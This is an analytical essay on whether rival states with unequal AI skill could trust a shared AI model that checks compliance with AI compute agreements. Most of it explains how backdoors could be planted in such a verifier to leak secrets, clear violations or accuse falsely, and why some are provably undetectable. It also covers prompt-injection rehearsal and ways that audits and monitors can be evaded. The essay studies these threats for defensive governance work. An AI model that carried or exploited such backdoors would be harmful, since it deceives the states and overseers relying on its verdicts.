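# Unequal AI capability between rival states and trust in a shared AI verifier

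## What is a shared verifier, and why must both sides be able to trust it?

A shared verifier is an AI model that two rival states both accept to read their confidential data and report only whether each state is keeping an agreement. The idea comes from research on how governments could check limits on AI development. To prove its good faith, a government usually has to reveal things it would rather hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines. A verifier that answers only yes or no and retains none of the data would remove most of the problem, provided that both states believe the answer and believe that the data was not retained.

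Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A is the stronger state here, whatever the size of B's army, because its engineers are better than B's at building models, hiding behaviour inside them and finding what others have hidden. Each state keeps training records, such as code, lists of data, and logs of which chips ran and for how long. These records would show whether a state has stayed within the limit, but they would also give a rival much of what it needs to copy the work. Each state therefore keeps its records at home in a sealed computer, where a model that both states approved in advance reads them and outputs either "compliant" or "not compliant".

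The verifier needs to be a model because some of its work takes judgement. If the rule only required adding up numbers, an ordinary program would do. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya distinguishes mechanical tasks, such as checking whether a deployed model is on an approved list, from those that take judgement, such as deciding whether a model's outputs show a forbidden use. Checking the limit between A and B involves both kinds of task. A state that wants to cheat can split one large training run into many small ones or label it as something else, and noticing this requires understanding the code and logs. Human inspectors could do that, but they remember what they read, and Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day.

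The example assumes the records are genuine, but ensuring that is a hard problem of its own. In Cankaya's design, small devices on the host's network cables compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic as it passes. When the inspecting state later asks for a random sample, the host must produce data that match the fingerprints. The shared verifier would judge what the data mean only after this check.

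### Host and inspector

Nuclear arms control has terms for the two sides of this arrangement: the host is the state whose secrets or facilities are being examined, and the inspector is the state that relies on the verdict. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, slides from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, Tolk (2007) described an information barrier as the technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspector while allowing an accurate check of what the host has declared. One such system, CIVET, analyses detector data from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result.

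The host and the inspector need different assurances from a shared verifier. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, slides for a meeting in Beijing, Marleau (2015) defined certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that its sensitive information remains secure, and authentication as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the inspected item. These aims conflict because the host, as Marleau noted, will want to own any digital equipment and vet it closely, and the more control the host has, the harder it is for the inspector to know that the code does what it should.

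In a treaty between two states, both usually play both parts. Uppsala University (2026) reported from a dataset of inspection arrangements that bilateral treaties rely on the parties inspecting each other 95% of the time. So B acts as host when the verifier reads B's records and as inspector when it reads A's. It needs certification in the first case and authentication in the second, and so does A. One model has to pass all four examinations. (Much of the AI literature says "prover" for the host and "verifier" for the inspector, so a "verifier" in those works is normally a state.)

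### Three backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only on inputs they choose. If A had more control over training the verifier, it could plant a backdoor that makes the verifier leak the other state's secrets, clear A of real violations, or falsely accuse the other state.

A leaking backdoor passes the host's secrets to the inspector, which here means passing B's secrets to A. The information barrier is a good defence because it limits the damage whatever the model computes. Each check has only two permitted answers, so it can reveal at most one bit. To steal a 256-bit encryption key through the verdicts alone, A would need at least 256 checks, and about half of the verdicts on B's honest records would have to be "not compliant", which B would notice. Cankaya is more concerned about small leaks, and says that even a few bits can matter when the machine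 holds model weights and training data. Information could also get past the barrier through the timing of an answer, or through faint changes in the light that carries it down a fibre. To prevent this, he proposes that the host's own equipment receive the answer and send it out as a new signal at randomized times.

A clearing backdoor harms the inspector by returning "compliant" when the host has broken the agreement. A writes its own training records, so it can easily slip in a trigger, such as an odd variable name in a configuration file. The barrier doesn't stop this, because "compliant" is a permitted answer, and B sees exactly what it would see if A were honest. Checking more records doesn't help either if A puts the trigger in every incriminating record. Cankaya gives the usual formula for the chance of catching at least one violation, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of A's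 records that show a violation and *n* is the number of records the verifier checks at random. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 95%. But the formula holds only if every check finds a violation where there is one. Here the trigger makes the verifier miss every violation, so the chance is zero for any *n*.

An accusing backdoor harms the host, B, by reporting a violation that did not happen. B knows that the verdict is false but may be unable to show it without opening the records that the barrier exists to protect. A cannot simply insert a trigger into those records, because B writes them. It would have to pick some feature that it expects to find there. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post about a working prototype, describes how such a trigger could also be used for espionage. The model checks whether the host uses a certain training technique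 and raises a false alarm only if it does. The alarm will be overturned on appeal, but by then the inspector has learned that the host uses the technique.

The post proposes an appeals process, arguing that evidence exists to disprove any false alarm. The accused party can submit that evidence to the same sealed machine, under prompts both sides have signed. This works for honest mistakes but less well for planted accusations, because the same model that made the accusation also evaluates the appeal.

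Accidental false alarms also do damage. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the inspector treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. A commenter on the online version of his draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, had the opposite worry, that AI inspectors might raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could dismiss a true one as another mistake. Either way, a false accusation caused by a backdoor could pass for an ordinary error.

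B could try all of this against A, but B would be less likely to hide a backdoor well, and A would be more likely to find it.

### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) made the general case for putting a model in this position in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They start from an old problem in cryptography, in which several parties hold private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and want to learn the value of an agreed function *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), but nothing else about each other's data. Cryptographers can do this with mathematical guarantees, but the overhead grows with the complexity of the function, and somebody must be able to write the function down precisely. Nobody can do that for the question of whether a state has hidden a large training run. They propose letting a capable model compute the answer inside what they call a Trusted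 Capable Model Environment, where the parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. One of their examples is close to the case of A and B. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its code secret, so a model reads the code and may answer only "YES" or "NO".

They set three requirements. The model must be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from the data it reads. Information flow must be explicitly controlled, so that data enter and leave only by agreed routes and each party can confirm that the right model and prompt are in use. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. In January 2025 they judged all three requirements only partly achievable.

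A capability gap affects some of these requirements much more than others. A weaker state can do much to ensure statelessness by physical means. It can keep the machine in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, give it memory that loses its contents without power, and cut the power after each use. It can enforce a two-word output with a very simple filter. Chips are harder to check, because a skilled manufacturer can alter them in ways that even an electron microscope can barely detect. Cankaya proposes running the same check on at least three computers, one trusted by each state and one from a third party, and releasing a result only if they all agree. This protects against a tampered chip but not against a backdoor in the model, because if all the computers run the same weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does), they will all return the same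 false verdict.

The remaining requirement is trustworthiness, which Shumailov and colleagues take for granted. Their threat model assumes that someone has already vetted the model and found no known backdoors. That may be reasonable between a company and its regulator, but A and B would dispute the vetting itself, since A is better at it and B has reason to fear what A has hidden. Proving that the right software ran would not settle this dispute. An article in Lawfare, a national security outlet, describes techniques that let one side be certain the correct code ran on the correct data without seeing the data. With a shared verifier, the "code" includes the weights, so these techniques can show that the agreed weights ran but not that those weights are free of backdoors.

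Incompetence is a separate risk. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a thousand random graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two connected points may share a colour. Of the solutions the model approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of all the correct solutions. A verifier with that record would wrongly flag about six in seven honest states. These figures are a poor guide to the models of 2026, but they show that a verifier can be unfit without anyone having tampered with it, and B would have to tell incompetence from tampering.

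### Black-box and white-box access

How thoroughly a state can vet a model depends on how much access it is given. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights and internal workings. Other levels of access fall between these two or go beyond them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that a serious evaluation may require permission to retrain the model on new examples or to study its sibling models.

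Nuclear inspectors met the same distinction. Tolk warned that performance tests will not detect a "hidden switch", a backdoor that lets an adversary make equipment behave correctly during testing and give altered results in use. His basic principles therefore included access to all source code. White-box access to a model looks like the same remedy, and it is better in one respect, because both states can keep identical copies of the weights for as long as they like and use a cryptographic comparison to check whether the copy in the sealed computer is the one they examined.

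A model's weights are harder to read than source code, which people write in a language that other people can follow. Tolk could define authentication as a check that equipment functions as specified, but no document specifies what each of the billions of numbers in a large model should be. Researchers have methods for turning those numbers into concepts that a human can understand, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes them as too immature to give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no feasible amount of querying will reveal. White-box access is therefore most useful to the state that is better able to interpret the weights, which in the example is A.

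Sharing the weights also lets a state experiment in private until it finds a prompt injection, which is text in the records that steers the model to the wrong answer, and then use it once on the real system. *Auditor in a box* treats this as a major difficulty of its own open-weight design, and Shumailov and colleagues cite it as a reason open models may not be the right choice. B cannot audit the model properly without the weights, but if both sides have them, A can practise attacks on its own copy.

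### What exists so far

Most work on verifying AI agreements does not rely on an AI verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both states have checked and that can run computations on private data. They think that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Such a data centre could house a shared verifier, but B would still need another way to decide whether to accept the model inside.

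Scher and Thiergart come closer with their proposed "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that two countries would design jointly to test each other's models without revealing secrets. They call AI-enabled verification in general under-explored, estimate that it would take one to four years to develop, and caution that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy. They write that joint design could give both countries faith that the bot has no backdoor that leaks sensitive information. They don't extend this claim to backdoors that make the bot wrongly clear or accuse a country. The claim also depends on each country's engineers being able to understand what the other's contribute, which a capability gap makes doubtful.

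Prototypes of the software exist. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside a secure region of a processor answers true-or-false questions about private files. *Auditor in a box* runs an open-weight model in similar hardware, under a plan that both parties sign, and its code is public. According to the post, a US–China deployment would need much more careful thought about hardware and software vulnerabilities. There is no public record of two states using an AI model to judge compliance with an agreement between them.

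None of these works focuses on two states of unequal skill. Cankaya lists backdoor detection among the open research questions for AI inspectors, but his threat model deliberately assumes the worst case, in which both adversaries have the world's most advanced cyber-offence capabilities. That is a sensible way to stress a security design, but it leaves out the weaker state, B.

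## How far apart are rival states in AI, and which gaps matter?

The United States and China build the world's most capable models, so they are the obvious pair of states for a shared verifier. On most recent measurements, the best Chinese models match American ones released four to eight months earlier. On this evidence, the United States would be state A in the example and China state B. But the measurements compare how well models perform tasks, and don't cover the skill B mainly needs, which is finding what A may have hidden in a model.

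### Measured lags

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May, Epoch AI (2026) found that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The difference was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

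The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from the gap between the United States and China, even though the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese companies also sell closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and an American company could release the best open model without changing China's own position. Developers can also delay releasing the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published test scores for its GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights for two weeks of safety testing with vetted partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Epoch AI measures the national gap separately and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

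The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, reached a similar figure by another method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The method, which comes from school testing, gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and every 200 points triple the odds of success. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

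DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of only two months. The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The two models nearly tied on one set of competition mathematics problems, at 97% and 100%, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The newsletter Interconnects points out that a few such tests strongly affect CAISI's overall score. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and private tests are useful because models may have seen public ones in training. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside hosting companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI guarded against that by running the model on its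 own servers and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

Leaderboard percentages make the gap look smaller still. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's estimate that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench leaderboard in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores usually rise.

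Cyber tasks are closer to auditing than mathematics is, because they include finding faults in other people's software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and on attacking simulated computer networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks, and like a model almost seven months older on the networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

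Later results suggest that the gap in cyber skills has not closed further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, tested whether models could turn 41 known software faults into working attacks. The leading American models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, for an average of 20 faults. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never did. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the top open model in cyber, six to seven months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall lag may grow to as much as nine months.

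### General capability and auditing skill

The size of the gap depends on the skill, even for a single model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of an American model six months older, while its cyber capability was similar to that of one four months older. The gap in auditing could be different again. None of CAISI's benchmarks tests whether a model can find behaviour that someone has hidden in another model, and AISI says that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

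Even the test of turning faults into attacks is much easier than an audit in one respect. The model receives the faulty program together with the patch that fixes it, so it knows that a fault exists and roughly where to look. B would have no patch, and there might be nothing to find. B's skill at finding also has to be measured against A's skill at hiding, and no exam that both states' models sit separately can do that. (Experiments on how detection varies with capability come later.)

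A country might also raise its models' scores without gaining the expertise behind them. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint congressional report, claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual technique is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The committee wants tighter measures against Chinese developers, so its claim needs independent support. But if the claim is right, Chinese engineers may know less about building a frontier model, and about where someone could hide something in one, than a lag of six or seven months suggests.

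**Interpretability** is the study of what a model is computing, based on its weights and internal activity. B needs this skill to use white-box access. No published measurement seems to compare the United States and China on it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that technical research on frontier AI safety has a long history in the United States and is newer in China, though he considers the American lead in tests and safeguards far from guaranteed.

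The two sides also have different models to practise on. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own machines, and any American laboratory can do the same and study the model's internals. Chinese researchers cannot do this with Claude or GPT-5.5, because the companies keep the weights secret. They can study open American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it scores about 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5. Chinese researchers can still develop general methods on their own country's models, but they lack experience with how A's best engineers build models, which would matter if A supplied the model for the verifier.

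**Red-teaming** means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing over the past four years, at first mainly to keep AI from disrupting the state's control of information. This work teaches officials to test many models, but it gives them little practice at finding a trigger that an expert has carefully hidden.

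CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 hint at how well developers can protect a model from hijacking. None of the publicly known prompt injections that CAISI planted in emails and documents hijacked the model. When CAISI used an automated system that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. A shared verifier would need to resist similar attacks hidden in the host's records.

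**Computing power.** 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and that Chinese models lag by six and a half months. The gap in computing power probably matters less for an audit than for building models. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, a thousand attempts of similar length would cost less than $50,000, which any government could afford. A's advantage is more in preparation, because A can train many models with known backdoors to practise both hiding and finding them.

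### Restricted and unreleased models

Auditors increasingly use AI models to read code, write test inputs and sort through the results. A can use its strongest model for this, but B usually can't. For example, Dong (2026) recounts in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, that Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April and at first gave it only to selected institutions. The public got it later, with extra guardrails. Anthropic presented this as responsible stewardship, but a rival state outside the chosen group would have had to audit without the model at first, and then with a version whose guardrails might refuse some of the work, because looking for weak points in the software around a verifier resembles preparing an attack on it.

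American government testers already have better access to American models than the public does. CAISI measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off, which stay on in the public versions. Chinese models are much easier for A to get than American models are for B, since A can download China's best open models as soon as the weights are released. A can therefore audit with both countries' models, while B has to rely on its own and whatever A's companies will sell it.

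Unreleased models also keep B from knowing how far behind it is, because the lags above cover only models that the public or outside testers have seen. Suppose the public lag is six months, but A privately uses a model three months ahead of anything it has released. B is then nine months behind and has no reliable way to find out. A few months can matter a great deal. AISI described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as bringing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

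This makes a clean audit hard to interpret. B can infer a minimum level of skill for A's engineers from A's published models, but not a maximum. If B finds nothing, the verifier may be clean, or A may have used a method that B has never seen. A is also uncertain about B, since Chinese developers can keep models secret too. However, a secret Chinese model would have to close the whole gap between the two states' published models before it gave B an advantage.

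### Chinese views of American evaluations

Dong uses the story of Mythos to criticize how American institutions decide which models are dangerous and who may use them. As Beijing sees it, she writes, tests that rely on American companies' closed models will always be entangled with those companies' interests. In her view, access follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. She accepts that the risks are real and grants Washington's complaint that a Chinese safety pledge means little without outside verification.

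American officials have given her some grounds for suspicion. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Secretary of Commerce calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that American AI "dominates". The measurements could still be right, and CAISI publishes much of its method. But China has to take the results of CAISI's private tests on trust, because it can't repeat them. If CAISI published those tests, developers could train on them, and the other side couldn't check whether they had.

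Each side already suspects the other's models of hidden behaviour. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The House committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, so politicians in the stronger state do not fully trust their own side's tests either.

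Dong proposes having third parties run tests that others can repeat, and designing the checks jointly. China needs its own experts for that, and the field shows signs of growing there. Xiao, who is also at Tsinghua, writes that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai now speak publicly about safety evaluation and that Chinese developers are increasingly willing to discuss governance. But public statements by executives are weak evidence of skill, and neither Xiao nor Sheehan gives figures for the number of researchers or their output, so it is hard to tell how quickly China is catching up in auditing.

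### States with no frontier developer

Most states have no company that trains models near the frontier. They can download the best open models, so their tools can be only a few months behind, but they have no control over how developers trained those models. China can at least audit a verifier with a model its own engineers built, while a state without a developer has to use a foreign model that may itself contain a backdoor. Such a state probably also has fewer people who have ever trained a large model.

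Britain's position is better than most. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, but Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since 2023. In their joint work on Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI compared the model with American models whose system-level safeguards were off. A state can therefore build real auditing skill without a frontier developer of its own. But Britain is a close ally of the United States, and a rival could not expect the same access.

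## Can a backdoor be made impossible to find?

A backdoor can be made impossible to find in some kinds of model and under some kinds of audit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone can plant certain backdoors so that no auditor with realistic computing power can tell the model from a clean one. The proofs rest on the same sort of assumptions as modern encryption. Where they apply, the gap in auditing skill between two states makes no difference, because even the best auditors can do no better than guess.

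"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and for a fee it tells applicants which small details to change so that the model approves them. The bank can test the model on as many ordinary applications as it likes and see nothing wrong. A backdoor that makes a shared verifier clear A would work the same way, with A altering details in its own training records. The example fits less well for a backdoor that makes the verifier accuse B, because B writes the records in that case.

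### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two trainers. An honest trainer runs an agreed training method and gets a model. A dishonest trainer runs some other method and gets a model together with a secret key, which lets it change almost any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which trainer produced the model. In symbols, for every efficient test *T*,

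|Pr[*T* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*T* flags a clean model]| ≤ negl(*n*).

Here *n* is a security parameter, which works like the length of an encryption key. "Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The quantity negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*, so it is effectively zero when *n* is large.

So the detection probability can't be noticeably higher than the rate of false alarms. If B's audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones. If B thinks before the audit that there is a 20% chance of a backdoor, the chance is still 20% after a clean result. If the same audit could catch the backdoor 80% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance to 5%.

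Measuring the model's accuracy is itself an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't make the model noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs. B therefore learns nothing about backdoors from a verifier's good benchmark score.

### Auditors who can only query the model

The first theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues shows that if one-way functions exist, then for every training method there is a backdoor that no efficient black-box audit can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but practically all encryption would fail if they didn't.

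This theorem is about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A verifier that can only answer "compliant" or "not compliant" is a classifier, even if it is a large language model, so the theorem applies to it. B could query it for years without finding a record on which it differs from a clean model.

The backdoor also has a property the paper calls non-replicability, which means that someone who has seen many altered inputs still can't produce a new one without the key. If B's intelligence service stole a few records that A had doctored, B would have proof of the backdoor but couldn't use it.

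An auditor with white-box access to the weights may be able to see that something is odd, and the paper's backdoor isn't designed to be hidden from such an auditor. But even with the weights, no efficient procedure can find an input that triggers the backdoor. B might therefore have grounds to reject the verifier without being able to demonstrate the fault to A or anyone else.

### Auditors who have the weights

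White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for two simple types of model. The first is random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through a layer of random numbers and trains only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) are infeasible even for quantum computers, an assumption that also underlies new encryption standards. The second is a random network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common kind of artificial neuron. Its proof assumes that finding a faint pattern planted in a large amount of random data is infeasible.

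In both cases the auditor can have every weight and all the training data. The planter can even run the agreed training program on the agreed data, because it only has to tamper with the random numbers that the program uses. A proof that the right program ran on the right data therefore wouldn't reassure B unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. (Whether two states could choose those numbers jointly is a question about treaty procedures, which come later.)

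The random Fourier result is weaker than it looks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the planter's. The backdoor is perfectly hidden, but it gives the planter no special power because the model was already that easy to fool.

Their own result avoids this weakness and extends to deep networks. It requires a first layer of fixed random numbers with fewer outputs than inputs, later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs, and whole-number inputs within a limited range. The planter can then take any input and produce a different one that the model treats as almost identical. In a verifier, this could make a record of a violation look like an honest one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,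 nobody else can efficiently find any two different inputs that the model treats as nearly so alike.

This backdoor is "statistically" undetectable, which means that even a test with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing. If the model's first layer compresses *n* inputs to *m* numbers, the most a test can gain is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, that is about ten percentage points, so the guarantee is weaker than one that limits the gain to a negligible amount. Unlimited computation doesn't help more because honestly trained models of this type contain such pairs of inputs too. An auditor with unlimited time could find one by exhaustive search, but couldn't tell whether the trainer already knew of it. The planter has hardly changed the model, and its advantage is knowing a weak spot that nobody else can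 feasibly find.

### Large language models

No one has proved that a planter can hide a backdoor in an ordinary large language model from an auditor who has the weights, or that a planter cannot. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proving that it is possible. Its result covers neural networks produced by any training method, but only if the honest trainer also obfuscates its models. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. For language models, the result also assumes a method of hiding messages in ordinary text. The obfuscation required is possible in theory but far too slow to use.

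The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues requires the model to be obfuscated, a condition B could easily refuse in a treaty. Developers don't obfuscate language models in this way, so B could insist on a verifier with ordinary weights and treat an obfuscated one as suspicious. The theorem would matter if A could persuade B that obfuscation was necessary, for instance to protect trade secrets in the model, which is the reason the paper gives for why companies might do it.

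The other white-box results don't apply directly to language models, because the proofs depend on a layer that stays random, and developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers could survive the many rounds of training that follow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims an extension to already-trained image classifiers, and explains that the earlier proofs were easier because everyone knows what the random weights of a clean model should look like.

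Nobody has a description of what a large language model without a backdoor looks like. This makes it harder to prove that a backdoor can't be found, but it also makes it harder for B to audit the verifier, because B has no clean standard to compare it with. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence that B could find a backdoor in practice.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on a language-model backdoor that no efficient auditor can trigger, even with the weights, but notes that it isn't fully undetectable to a white-box auditor. So for now a planter could ensure that B never sees the verifier misbehave, but couldn't rule out B noticing something strange in the weights.

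### Secrecy and skill

The advantage in these theorems comes from holding a secret. Suppose B, the weaker state, plants a backdoor covered by one of them, and A audits the model. A's engineers may know the theorem better than B's do, and if it is a white-box result, they can examine every weight. But they don't have B's key, and because B chose it at random, their experience doesn't help them guess it. B would be in the same position if A had planted the backdoor.

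More computing power hardly helps either. America's estimated 16-fold lead over China would make a key that takes 2^128 steps to find as hard as one that takes 2^124, which is still infeasible. The symmetry would break only if one state had secretly learned to solve the mathematical problem behind the proof, or if the planter made a mistake carrying out the scheme. A is less likely than B to make such a mistake and more likely to notice one.

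A may also have more opportunities to plant a backdoor. If A trains the verifier alone, only A can tamper with the weights or the random numbers. If the two states build it together, both can, and A's better auditors don't protect A from a backdoor planted by B. With this kind of backdoor, access to the training therefore matters more than skill at auditing. The stronger state has as much reason as the weaker one to want to control that access.

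A capability gap matters when detecting a backdoor is possible but difficult. That is true of the backdoors that resist every query but leave traces in the weights, because noticing and disguising those traces both take skill. It also seems to be true of backdoors planted through training data alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a planter can't get a cryptographic advantage if its trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those labelled examples taught the model the rule, an auditor with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

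Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was simple, the planter's and the auditor's success rates rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both rates stayed at chance.

The result is of limited use to B. It is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is different from noticing that a model has one. It also assumes that the auditor has labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. B never sees A's records, so it is unlikely to have any examples from A's use of a trigger. The result also doesn't cover a planter who can write to the weights directly, choose the random numbers or optimize the training inputs against a secret key.

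Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detection method can work against every possible planter unless the data can take only a very small number of values. A method therefore has to assume something, openly or not, about how the planter behaves. They stress that detection can still succeed in particular cases, and it often has. But an auditor needs a good idea of what to look for, and A's greater practice at planting backdoors should give it better ideas than B has. Experiments are needed to measure the size of this advantage.

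### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In all these results, the auditor examines the model but does not change it. An auditor who is allowed to change the model or how it is used has other options.

The obvious defence is to train the model a little more in the hope of damaging the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a planter can defeat this by converting any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. This is a theoretical result, but a white-box auditor would probably be highly suspicious of a network that training can't change. It is still unknown whether a planter could make a backdoor that both survives retraining and stays hidden from white-box auditors.

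Another defence averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. It works if the alterations are larger than the ones the planter relies on and if the correct answer rarely depends on small details. But a planter who knows the size of the alterations can prepare for them. Training records also fit the second condition poorly, because one digit in a log can determine whether a training run was permitted.

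Two years later, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) took a more ambitious approach, which is to remove a backdoor without having to find it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* (starting again from zero at *n*) and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Someone who corrupted the program's answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

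Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning and prove that, under certain conditions, it removes every backdoor, including undetectable ones, using only queries. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample of correctly labelled cases. The main condition is that the correct answers are close to a function with a known simple structure, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The user must also know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The procedure has to take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could do that instead.

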